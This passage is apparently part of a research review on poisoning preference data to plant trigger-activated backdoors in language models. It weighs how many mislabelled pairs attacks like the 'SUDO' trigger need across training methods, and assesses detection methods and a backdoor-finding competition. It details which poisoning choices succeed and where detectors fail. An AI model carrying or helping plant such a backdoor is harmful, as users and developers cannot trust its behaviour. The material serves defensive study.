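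In a test of poisoned prompts, the judge also has to be independent of the reward model, because the attack relies on that model's mistakes. Where the judge and the reward model disagree, people could read a sample of the replies to find out which is wrong, without being told which model wrote each reply or whether its prompt contained the keyword.

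## From reward to behaviour, and how much poison is enough

With "SUDO" as the trigger, 212 mislabelled pairs were enough to reverse a reward model's judgement. But users talk to the policy, not the reward model, and Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as many mislabelled pairs to make the policy misbehave too. Any figure for how much poison an attack needs therefore depends on which model the study tested, as well as on the training method, the trigger and what the study counted as success.

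### What has to happen during reinforcement learning

A corrupted reward model can train the policy to respond to a trigger only if the trigger appears in the prompts used for reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts, some of which contain "SUDO". If the developer used prompts from another source, the secret string would almost certainly be missing, and training would never reward the policy for responding to it.

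A common trigger word, such as a politician's name, helps the attacker because users will put it into the training prompts on their own. But how common the word is also makes the reward model harder to corrupt.

The policy must also sometimes write the bad reply, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen what it samples. Suppose the policy writes one reply per prompt and answers triggered prompts with abuse 1% of the time. In one pass through the data, it will write about two abusive replies if there are 212 triggered prompts and about 21 if there are 2,127. Each rewarded example makes the next one more likely, so having more of them early on can make a large difference. Guo and colleagues sampled many replies from safety-trained models and found harmful ones that a single attempt would rarely produce, which shows that safety training had made such replies rare but had not removed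 them.

The KL penalty then limits how far the policy can move. For two possible replies, the best attainable policy satisfies

odds of abuse = odds under the starting model × e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the abusive reply's lead in reward and β is the size of the penalty. If abuse starts at 1%, its odds are 1 to 99, and it needs a lead of about 4.6β to become as likely as the polite reply. If it starts at 0.01%, it needs about 9.2β. A reply that is a hundred times rarer thus needs only twice the lead in reward. But the policy has to write a hundred times as many replies, on average, before it produces one. For very rare replies, sampling is probably the bigger obstacle.

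The formula doesn't include the share of prompts that contain the trigger, because it gives the best policy for each prompt separately. If training reached that policy, a triggered prompt would have the same effect however many ordinary prompts were in the training data. More poison helps because real training stops well before that point, and because the policy also has to carry the behaviour over to prompts it hasn't seen.

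### The "SUDO" attack on the whole pipeline

Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned 7B reward models to tune LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, running PPO for one pass through the prompts. They then collected replies to 224 test prompts with and without "SUDO", and scored the replies with a clean reward model. They removed the trigger before scoring so that only the replies could change the score.

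The backdoor appeared in both models at a poisoning rate of 5% and was stronger at 10%. In the harmlessness half of Anthropic's dataset, 5% is about 2,127 pairs. If 40 annotators shared the work evenly, at least two of them would have to deliberately mislabel everything they saw to poison that many.

The published samples show that the change could be abrupt. One prompt asked whether to run over a person who was blocking a car. With "SUDO" added, the 13B model trained at 4% poisoning replied, "Sorry, what was that?" The one trained at 5% replied, "Yes! That's the only way to get them out of the way." The 7B model at 5% only gave a rambling reply about driving a truck, so the backdoor was still unreliable at that rate.

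The reward model had hardly changed between those two rates. Rando and Tramèr suggest that extra poison helps by making the reward model more confident in its reversed judgements and by giving the policy more triggered prompts on which to learn that harmful replies earn high rewards. They did not vary these two factors separately.

They also tried four changes to the 7B attack at a poisoning rate of 3%:

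- A second pass of PPO made the attack work, though less well than 5% poisoning with one pass.
- Poisoning only conversations about murder also worked, but the backdoor spread poorly to other harmful topics.
- Training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness made no difference to how the backdoor generalised.
- Poisoning the pairs with the largest difference in harm had produced a thoroughly reversed reward model, but Rando and Tramèr report no success with the policy.

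The reward model trained on the murder conversations had also reversed its ratings for other kinds of harm, so a reward model can generalise a backdoor even when the policy trained on its ratings learns that backdoor only in part.

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models on the 5% and 10% poisoned data using supervised fine-tuning alone, and the backdoor did not carry over to new prompts either. The supervised data included the helpfulness half, which diluted the poison to about 2.5% and 5%. But PPO succeeded with 5% poison, so dilution is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

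Guo and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from an automatic checker. With 200 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model trained by supervised fine-tuning produced harmful output in 78.8% of tests that resembled its training data, but in only 38.9% of tests involving other kinds of harm. With reinforcement learning, the same model produced harmful output in 68.9% and 81.9% of these tests, respectively. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the model particular responses, while reinforcement learning seems to have taught it a more general tendency to produce harmful output.

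Rando and Tramèr report that the average harmlessness score without the trigger stayed the same as poisoning increased. That score doesn't measure whether replies are useful, so a steady score doesn't show that the backdoored models would seem normal. In the published samples, the models trained at 10% poisoning answered ordinary prompts with three dots, and even the unpoisoned models often replied only "Sorry, what?" Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training sometimes produced useless text. A developer would probably have noticed problems with these models that were unrelated to the backdoor.

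The replies in the preference data also came from Anthropic's models, not from the LLaMA-2 models under attack. In a live system, annotators would rank replies from the developer's own model, and an attacker could choose prompts to suit that model. Rando and Tramèr warn that the attack might behave differently in that setting.

### How repeated selection amplifies a habit

Best-of-N training gave very different results. For their brand attack, Baumgärtner and colleagues used FLAN-T5 XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters. The table shows how often six of the 24 poisoned models mentioned the name in the intended tone, first after supervised fine-tuning and then after each round of best-of-N training. In each round, the poisoned reward model picked the best of 32 replies for further training.

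| Name and tone | Dataset | After supervised fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees, positive | Anthropic | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Shell, negative | Anthropic | 1.5% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 52.2% |
| Pfizer, negative | Anthropic | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Pfizer, positive | Reddit | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Coca-Cola, positive | Reddit | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
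| Shell, negative | Reddit | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Selecting one reply from many can make a rare mention common. If a model mentions refugees in 3% of its replies, the chance that at least one of 32 independent replies mentions them is 1 − 0.97³², or 62%. If the reward model always chose a reply that mentioned refugees, 62% of the next round's training examples would mention them. The actual increases were smaller, but they compounded over three rounds.

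Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the mentions kept rising and reached at least 10% after the third round. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. They suggest that an attacker who can poison only the reward model needs a language model that already mentions the name in more than 5.3% of its replies. Every attack that started above that level succeeded, but so did six that started below it, including the one meant to produce praise for refugees. The 5.3% figure therefore seems to mark a level at which success was likely, rather than a minimum.

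Much of the growth in mentions still required the corrupted reward. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model rank the same replies, it rarely chose replies containing the mentions until most of them did.

Several differences could explain why the pattern spread much more easily in the brand attack than in the "SUDO" experiments. The brand attack had no trigger, so every prompt gave the policy a chance to earn the planted reward. The model wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the procedure did not include a KL penalty. Poisoned demonstrations had also taught the model to mention Coca-Cola before the first round, and nothing in its safety training discouraged this.

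The attacks with a negative tone are more relevant to a toxicity backdoor than those with a positive one. All six positive attacks on Anthropic's data ended above 99%, while the best negative attack on either dataset reached 75.2%. Abuse is probably rarer than criticism in a model's ordinary replies, so it could be even harder to amplify.

### Training without a separate reward model

DPO trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, so the model doesn't have to sample a bad reply, because the poisoned pair already contains one. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO and three other methods that learn from preference data: identity preference optimisation (IPO), KTO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). Baumann questions the robustness of all four.

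*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether DPO needs as little poison as the reward model did, using the same harmlessness data and three models of about 7 billion parameters. It compared random poisoning with an attack that selects the most influential pairs. To find those pairs, the attacker trains a copy of the model on clean data and picks the pairs whose labels the copy fits by the widest margin. The next table shows how harmful GPT-4 judged Llama 2 7B's replies to triggered prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5.

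| Share of pairs poisoned | Random, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Selected, 2 epochs | Selected, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

With DPO, randomly poisoning 1% of the data had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%, and the ratings rose clearly only at 4% or 5%. DPO therefore needed about the same rate as PPO, even though it has no separate reward model. So these attacks can't need thousands of pairs only because the backdoor weakens between the reward model and the policy.

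The DPO loss may be another reason, because it depends only on how the two replies' probabilities change relative to each other. Training can lower the loss by making both replies less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. A model can then rank an insult above a polite reply and still hardly ever write an insult.

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, can do as much as poisoning 4% to 5% at random. GPT-4's ratings after five epochs support this. By a clean reward model's scores, however, the selected 0.5% did less harm than a random 5% (2.46 against 4.26). After two epochs, the selected 0.5% had little effect by either measure.

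An annotator planning an attack would also need to know which model the developer will train, or they could easily choose the wrong pairs. The influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, the other two models. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that training for more epochs and using a smaller β made the backdoor stronger, as expected if the KL penalty limits it. Without a trigger, the attack needed much more poison. Even the selection method had to corrupt 25% of the data to match the effect of corrupting 50% at random.

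In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison of 22 models, almost entirely with DPO. They left supervised fine-tuning clean and poisoned 3% of Anthropic's preference data. Each poisoned prompt ended with the trigger "What do you think?", and the preferred reply mentioned Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration. They measured how much more often a poisoned model mentioned the target term after the trigger than a clean-trained model did. The table gives this difference in percentage points for a few models.

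| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 47.0 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 77.4 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 79.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66.5 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 18.5 |

The poisoning rate was the same in every test, yet the share of replies affected ranged from almost none to almost all. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. A threshold measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another model's threshold, and how easily a given model can be poisoned can also depend heavily on the name used.

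The trigger mattered as much as the model. Fu and colleagues repeated the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B with other triggers at the same 3% poisoning rate. "SUDO" raised mentions of Tesla by 96.6 points and "energy saving mode" by 93.6, while "please" raised them by only 6.7. They conclude that triggers tend to work better when they don't fit the surrounding text. Honest pairs containing "please" would also weaken the attack. But "think" raised mentions by 56.8 points, so ordinary words are not always poor triggers.

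Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5%. They describe the relation between the rate and the mentions as "log-linear" and infer that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. Their formula for Tesla in Llama-3-8B is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the poisoned share, both as fractions. With natural logarithms, this gives 0.06% without poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The growth is exponential, which means that small amounts of poison do very little until the rate reaches a few per cent. The relation can't continue indefinitely either. For Trump in the same model, the formula exceeds 100% at a rate of about 2.7%.

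In a second attack, Fu and colleagues swapped labels to make models worse at a particular quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The version closest to a toxicity backdoor targeted the harmlessness of Llama-2-7B. With the trigger, the model's harmlessness score, measured by a separate reward model, fell by 22.7 points under DPO and 15.9 under IPO, the most resistant of five methods. Under robust DPO, which is designed for noisy labels, the score still fell by 19.4 points. Random labelling mistakes don't follow a trigger, so a method built to handle them may not protect against a consistent attack.

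A backdoor can also spread beyond the exact triggers in the data. In another test, Fu and colleagues added a line giving the current year to each prompt, with 2022 or 2023 on clean examples and 2024 or 2025 on poisoned ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although the model had never trained on those years. If the triggers form an obvious series, an attacker may therefore not need poisoned examples for every one. Politicians' names don't form such a series, so this result gives no reason to expect a backdoor to spread from one politician to another.

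### Can 1% and 5% both be right?

Chen and colleagues reported higher toxicity after poisoning 1% of their prompts, while Rando and Tramèr needed 5%, or 3% with extra help. Both studies used PPO on 7B versions of LLaMA-2, so their figures appear to conflict.

Chen and colleagues' 1% was about 40 prompts, while Rando and Tramèr's 5% was about 2,127 pairs, more than 50 times as many poisoned examples. Measuring the 5% against both halves of Anthropic's data, which the supervised stage used, lowers it to 2.5% but doesn't change this difference in number.

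Differences in goals and measures explain more of the gap. Rando and Tramèr wanted a model that refuses harmful requests to start obeying them, and they looked for a visible shift in its replies. Chen and colleagues counted any rise in mean toxicity after the keyword, a standard that the DPO experiments show is much easier to meet. With a random 0.1% of the pairs poisoned, or about 43, the clean reward model's harm score for Llama 2 rose by 0.34 after five epochs. With 1% poisoned it rose by 0.36, and with 5% by 4.26. If any increase counted as a successful attack, 43 mislabelled pairs would be enough, even though ten times as many raised the score by only 0.02 more.

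This could account for the trigger effect of 0.029 that Chen and colleagues found at 1% with selected prompts. A lenient measure is less likely to explain the effect of 0.176 they found with generated prompts.

Those prompts were crafted for the purpose, whereas Rando and Tramèr mostly poisoned pairs at random. Selected pairs worked better under DPO, so careful crafting could plausibly cut the amount of poison needed several-fold. But Pathmanathan and colleagues chose their pairs with a copy of the target model. Chen and colleagues practised on GPT-2. Their attack also left the reward model intact, so most toxic replies would still have earned low rewards, which should increase the amount of poison needed.

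The amount of optimisation also differed, although both studies report it in "epochs". Rando and Tramèr use the word for a pass through all the prompts, while Chen and colleagues' 20 to 40 epochs are passes over the same batch of replies. Reusing a batch that many times could considerably strengthen a few rewarded replies, just as a second pass helped the "SUDO" attack at 3%. No experiment has matched the two set-ups closely enough to measure this effect.

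The rest may be due to chance, because Chen and colleagues' best result at 1% comes from a single run and the same method was much weaker at 5%.

The two figures are therefore compatible, mainly because they describe different effects. The 1% figure is weak evidence that a small attack can raise a toxicity score, and the 5% figure is better evidence of how much random mislabelling it takes to change a model's behaviour. Neither is a general threshold, so a developer who could guarantee that less than 5% of the data was poisoned would still not be safe from a better-chosen attack.

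### Does the share matter, or the number?

Larger datasets offer some protection against an attack that needs a fixed share of the data, because the attacker has to supply more examples, but none against an attack that needs a fixed number. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues analyse how many synthetic preference examples an attacker needs to make training produce a chosen policy, and compare RLHF with another way of learning from preferences.

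For a secret string, the number of poisoned examples should matter more than their share of the data, because no clean examples contradict them. If a developer adds enough clean data to cut the poisoned share to a tenth, each training step contains a tenth as much poison on average, but a full pass through the data takes ten times as many steps. The total push towards the backdoor stays about the same, unless the extra clean training gradually erases it.

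When the trigger is a common word, honest examples containing it counteract the poisoned ones, and their number grows with the dataset. Suppose a politician's name appears in one of every 500 honest preference pairs. A dataset of 50,000 pairs then has about 100 honest pairs with the name, and one of 5 million has about 10,000. An attacker who wants to outnumber them needs a hundred times as many poisoned pairs in the larger dataset. The relevant measure is then the poisoned share of the pairs that contain the name, which could be high even when the poisoned share of the whole dataset is tiny.

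The best evidence for a fixed number comes from Guo and colleagues' attack on reinforcement learning with automatic checks. They kept the number of poisoned problems constant, changed the amount of clean data, and found similar results throughout. They also trained models on the 200 poisoned problems alone. For mathematics, Llama-3-8B then produced harmful output in 74.0% of tests with the trigger, compared with 75.7% when about 8,000 clean problems were mixed in, which reduced the poisoned share to about 2%.

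This attack used a long, distinctive trigger that never appeared in the clean problems, so it fits the argument about secret strings. The attacker didn't have to corrupt the checker, because it already ignored harmful content. When Guo and colleagues compared training methods with 50, 100 and 200 poisoned examples, RLHF was the hardest to backdoor. They attribute this to the need to poison both the reward model and the data, and to the signal still being too weak to change the policy much.

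The checker attack also worked on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. After training on mathematics, the model produced harmful output in 84.2% of triggered tests, up from 22.5%. Extra reasoning did not protect against the backdoor. The rate was 83.0% when the chain was short and 87.0% when it was longest, a difference too small to show that long reasoning makes harmful output more likely.

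Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion, that the share of poisoned prompts seems to matter more than their number. Training the policy for two passes at 3% poisoning used about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than the roughly 2,130 in one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. However, the reward model trained at 3% was also less thoroughly reversed, so worse rewards may explain the difference. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the reward model and the triggered prompts the same and changing only the number of ordinary prompts.

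The false-news experiments by Hilel and colleagues fall between these results. Adding more ordinary ratings cut the poisoned share from 33% to 9%, which weakened the attack, but by a much smaller proportion.

The final table compares the main experiments. The poisoning rates apply to different kinds of data, and the experiments measure outcomes differently, so a lower rate doesn't by itself mean a stronger attack.

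| Study | Stage poisoned | Rate | Model | Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Labels, with prompts reused in PPO | 5% (about 2,127 pairs) | LLaMA-2, 7B and 13B | "SUDO" brings out harmful replies | Clean reward model's score |
| Rando and Tramèr | The same | 3% (about 1,276 pairs) | LLaMA-2, 7B | Works with two passes, or mostly on one topic | Clean reward model's score |
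| Wang and colleagues | Labels for PPO | 5% (about 16,500 pairs) | LLaMA-7B | Replies grow by 15.5 tokens after "How" and 8.8 otherwise | Reply length |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Preference pairs and demonstrations for best-of-N | 1% or 4.6% of pairs, 5.1% or 2.3% of demonstrations | FLAN-T5 XXL, 11B | 18 of 24 attacks succeed, without a trigger | Mentions in the intended tone |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompts for PPO | 1% (about 40 prompts) | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | Trigger effect of 0.029 or 0.176, with no clean-trained control | Toxicity score |
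| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels for DPO | 4–5% at random, 0.5% if selected | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, about 7B | Trigger brings out harmful replies | GPT-4's ratings and a clean reward model |
| Fu and colleagues | Preference pairs for DPO | 3% | 22 models, 0.5B to 32B | Average increase of 0.7 to 81.9 points | Mentions of a name |
| Hilel and colleagues | Votes for KTO | 1,000 votes among 2,000 or 10,000 ordinary ratings | Zephyr-7B-beta | False answers rise to 85% or 73% | Multiple-choice questions |
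| Guo and colleagues | Problems for training with automatic checks | About 2% (200 problems) | Five models, 3B to 14B | Harmful output in 61–76% of triggered tests, 11–26% for clean-trained models | Share of harmful outputs |

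## Detecting a planted trigger in the data, the reward model or the finished model

No poisoning rate is safe for every model and trigger, so a developer who suspects poisoning has to look for it. A company that trained its own model can examine the preference data, the reward model and the finished model. Someone who downloads a model has only its parameters, and a customer who uses one through a website sees only its replies.

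### Filtering out unusual examples

The simplest filters remove training examples that look different from the rest. One of them, spectral signatures, relies on poisoned examples producing unusual activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, gives each example an outlier score based on its activations, removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) reports a test on models with 350 million parameters that complete computer code. Many of the examples with the highest scores were clean, and removing clean examples can make the retrained model worse.

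Wang and colleagues tried a cruder filter against their attack, which made replies longer. They discarded the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss, since a false label should be hard for a model to fit. This weakened the attack, but the retrained model gave more harmful replies, possibly because the filter also removed genuine labels on difficult cases. The filter is also weak against attacks that use a trigger, because a reward model that has learned the backdoor fits the poisoned pairs well, so their loss is low by the end of training.

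A filter can also use the reward model's scores. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), such detectors caught at most 8.6% of poisoned pairs when set to flag 5% of clean ones. If 1% of a dataset were poisoned, fewer than 2% of the flagged pairs would actually be poisoned. These reward models scored images, so the figures may not apply to text.

A perplexity filter removes text that a language model predicts poorly. It could catch "SUDO" at the end of an ordinary question, but also many typing errors and scraps of code from honest users. It would miss a politician's name in a normal sentence. It might catch the prompts that Chen and colleagues generated, because an automated search that adjusts a prompt can make it read oddly. The prompts they selected from existing text would be harder to catch.

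Searching for harmful content doesn't single out the poisoned examples in data collected to teach a model to be harmless. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) explain that honest annotators write prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the safer reply. An honest pair and a poisoned one can therefore contain the same request for a forged identity card and the same two replies, and differ only in the trigger and in which reply the annotator preferred. A developer who deleted every pair with a harmful reply would also delete the examples that teach the model to refuse.

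### Checking labels against a trusted model

A developer with a reward model trained on trusted data can use it to rescore every pair and flag the labels that conflict with its scores. This works poorly on individual pairs because many honest labels conflict too. Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned reward model ranked about 27% of pairs differently from the human labelers. In their smallest attack, which poisoned 212 of about 42,500 pairs, a trusted model of the same quality would flag about 155 poisoned pairs and 11,400 honest ones.

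Sorting the disagreements by the words in the prompt should work much better. In the pairs with "SUDO", the trusted model would disagree with about 73% of the labels. A politician's name would be harder to spot, because honest pairs contain it too. Suppose the name appears in 200 pairs and an attacker has mislabelled half of them. The trusted model would then disagree with about 100 of the 200 labels, compared with 54 at the usual rate. Chance would rarely add more than about 13 disagreements, so the name would stand out. A developer who checked thousands of words would need a stricter threshold, though.

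This calculation assumes that the attacker picked pairs at random. Someone who mislabelled only close decisions would cause fewer clear disagreements, but would also teach the reward model less. Honest annotators may disagree more than usual about a controversial politician, so an unusual rate is a reason to read the pairs but doesn't prove sabotage. Poisoned prompts for reinforcement learning have no labels, so this check can't find them.

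### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

An influence function estimates how the loss on a chosen set of test examples would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The formula is

influence = −(gradient of the test loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training example's loss)

A gradient shows how a loss changes as each parameter changes. Giving a training example more weight moves the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹ times the example's gradient, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If this raises the test loss, the influence is positive and the example harms whatever the test set measures.

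H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers approximate it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, also compressed the gradient for each training example from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. This reduces storage for their 15,000 training pairs from 2.4 terabytes to about 4 gigabytes.

Min and colleagues took preference pairs from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data and flipped some labels to favour long replies (6.56% of labels) or flattering ones (4.17%). To find the long-reply flips, they used a test set of 2,629 pairs in which the preferred reply was short and helpful. For flattery, they used 171 pairs in which the preferred reply was helpful and objective. Influence scores identified the flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors did. When they applied the method to the original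 data, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. Those were presumably ordinary mistakes, and anyone looking for deliberately flipped labels would have to sort through many like them.

The method depends on the test set, which is a serious problem when the trigger is unknown. A pair with "SUDO" in the prompt mostly affects replies to other prompts with "SUDO", so it may look harmless on a test set without that string. A developer worried about a particular politician could build a test set that ranks polite answers about that person above abusive ones, and influence scores might then pick out the pairs responsible. The method is therefore better suited to tracing a backdoor that someone has already noticed than to finding a new one. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that it is promising for removing noisy labels, but it requires so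 much computation that the experiments were limited to one small dataset.

### Did the brand attack really escape detection?

Baumgärtner and colleagues call detection ineffective against their brand attack because the poisoned pairs are hard to tell from clean ones. They compared the poisoned replies with the good replies from which PaLM 2 had produced them, and found them highly similar in meaning and wording. They conclude that anomaly detection or clustering could not easily filter out the poisoned replies, but they report no trial of a detector.

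Some of their other measurements suggest that a detector might have worked. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the longer one in 58.9% of honest pairs. When a poisoned reply was paired with a rejected one, the poisoned reply was longer in 73.0% of cases. Overall word choice also differed more between poisoned and good replies (a KL divergence of 0.27) than between good and rejected ones (0.15).

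The brand name is probably the easiest clue to spot. All three kinds of poisoned pair contain a reply that mentions it, so the attack added 2,000 mentions to a dataset of about 44,000 pairs. A developer who counted names would find Pfizer, for example, in roughly one pair in 23, often in replies to questions unrelated to medicine. An attacker could use fewer pairs or hide one name among several, but the published attack did neither.

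### Testing the reward model with candidate words

In a paired test of a reward model, the tester takes pairs of replies for which trusted people have already chosen the better one. The tester scores both replies, adds a candidate word to the prompt, scores them again and counts how often the ranking reverses. Rando and Tramèr tested accuracy with and without "SUDO" in much the same way, and even the 32-point drop they found at 0.5% poisoning would show clearly with 100 pairs.

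The test takes little compute because it doesn't require generating replies. Checking 1,000 words on 100 pairs takes about 200,000 scores. The tester should try each word in several places, since a reward model may respond to a word only when it comes at the end of a prompt. The test can't detect an attack like Chen and colleagues', which leaves the reward model unchanged.

When the attacker's target is a brand in the reply, the tester changes the name there instead. Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target with a similar name, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola and BP for Shell. With Anthropic's data, the poisoned reward models scored replies containing the target name above the original good reply 87.8% of the time, and replies containing the substitute name 63.8% of the time. A clean model preferred the replies with the target name only 22.2% of the time. The effect had therefore partly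 spread to similar names, so a tester who tried Pepsi might have noticed a problem even if the attacker had chosen Coca-Cola.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a detector that examines a reward model's activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Each feature tends to correspond to a more recognisable concept than a single activation does. The researchers measured how the features differed between the two replies in each pair, then trained a small classifier on those differences to distinguish pairs where "SUDO" had reversed the preference from normal pairs.

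On Anthropic's data, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time. An identical classifier that used the original activations was right 54.3% of the time, close to guessing. The researchers also used the features to mark the words in a prompt that contributed most to the reversal, and this method consistently picked out the trigger.

These results are good for recognising a trigger that someone has already found. The classifier learned from examples containing "SUDO", taken from a reward model trained with 10% poisoned data. The researchers report that sparse features also kept their advantage on variants absent from the training data, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no examples to train the classifier on.

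*SAFER* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to the preference data to identify annotations that strongly affect how a reward model judges safety. It cites earlier work in which attackers flipped only 0.3% of labels and got past conventional defences.

### The 2024 competition to find backdoors

Rando, Tramèr and others organised a competition in 2024 to see whether people could find a trigger in a finished model. They planted a different trigger in each of five copies of LLaMA-2-7B, using Rando and Tramèr's attack with 25% of the training data poisoned. For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its replies as harmful as possible when added to any question. A clean reward model scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

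The entrants received the models, the clean reward model and a training set of 42,000 pairs. A month before the deadline, the organisers also revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The table compares the planted triggers with the best entry for each model.

| Planted trigger | Score without a trigger | Score with the planted trigger | Best entry |
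|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| A string of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

The total score across the five models was 12.0 without any trigger, −37.7 with the planted triggers, and −33.4 with the triggers from the winning team, TML. TML's triggers therefore lowered the score by about 91% as much as the planted ones did.

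The two best teams looked for tokens whose embeddings had changed unusually during training. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model stores for a token, and training on a trigger changes the embeddings of the trigger's tokens. All five models had started from the same base, so the teams could compare each model's embeddings with those of the other four. For four of the models, this cut TML's list of candidate tokens from about 32,000 to between 33 and 62. TML then randomly changed one token at a time in a candidate trigger and kept any change that made the replies more harmful.

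Krystof Mitka, who came second, found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except for the exclamation mark. For the second trigger, the embeddings pointed to "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and he guessed the rest. The third team, Cod, searched for strings that made a model likely to begin a harmful reply. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best strings found so far.

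A string can make a model misbehave without being the planted trigger. The string that team TML submitted for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model produced more harmful replies than the trigger did, but shared no tokens with it. The team had found a jailbreak, which would show that the model is unsafe but not that someone had poisoned it.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a developer is unlikely to have several models trained from the same starting point on differently poisoned data. They also used five times the poisoning rate that the original attack needed, which may have made the changed embeddings easier to see. The entrants knew that every model contained a backdoor, so the competition could not measure the methods' false-alarm rates.

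### ToxScreen and models of unknown origin

*ToxScreen*, a benchmark released by Hughes, Xing and colleagues in July 2026, gives the auditor less help. The auditor has the model's parameters and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data, has no clean model for comparison, and can't be sure that the model is poisoned.

The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored versions of six models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B. Hughes and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour, mostly with 10% of the data poisoned. Some backdoors stop a model from refusing harmful requests or make it label dangerous messages as safe. Others make the model's replies strongly negative, either in general or about one person.

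In their most successful method, Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves and added each candidate at the position where the trigger appeared in training. The test therefore shows how well ranking works when the auditor already has the right string on the list.

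Hughes and colleagues give no overall false-alarm rate, but in some models false alarms would have been constant. The planted trigger ranked first in one backdoored Qwen3-4B, but that rank meant nothing because 97% of the random tokens also made the model label dangerous messages as safe. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random tokens each made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In another Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only 345th. Clean versions produced no comparable outliers in the safety-label tests. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model so easily misled is itself suspicious, though careless training could have the same effect.

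They also searched for the trigger with greedy coordinate gradient, which uses the model's gradients to choose which token in a string to replace next. The search found jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly changes to the prompt affect the link between the model's parameters and a behaviour such as refusal. They write this measure as σ₁ and calculate

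ρ = σ₁ with the candidate string ÷ σ₁ without it

A planted trigger tends to make ρ low, which Hughes and colleagues interpret as the trigger routing the computation around the parameters responsible for refusal. Jailbreaks tend to lower ρ less. Keeping only candidates that worked on at least 30% of prompts and had a ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues don't give the counts behind this result, and they state a cut-off of 0.70 elsewhere, so the method needs a test on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

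### Public figures as triggers

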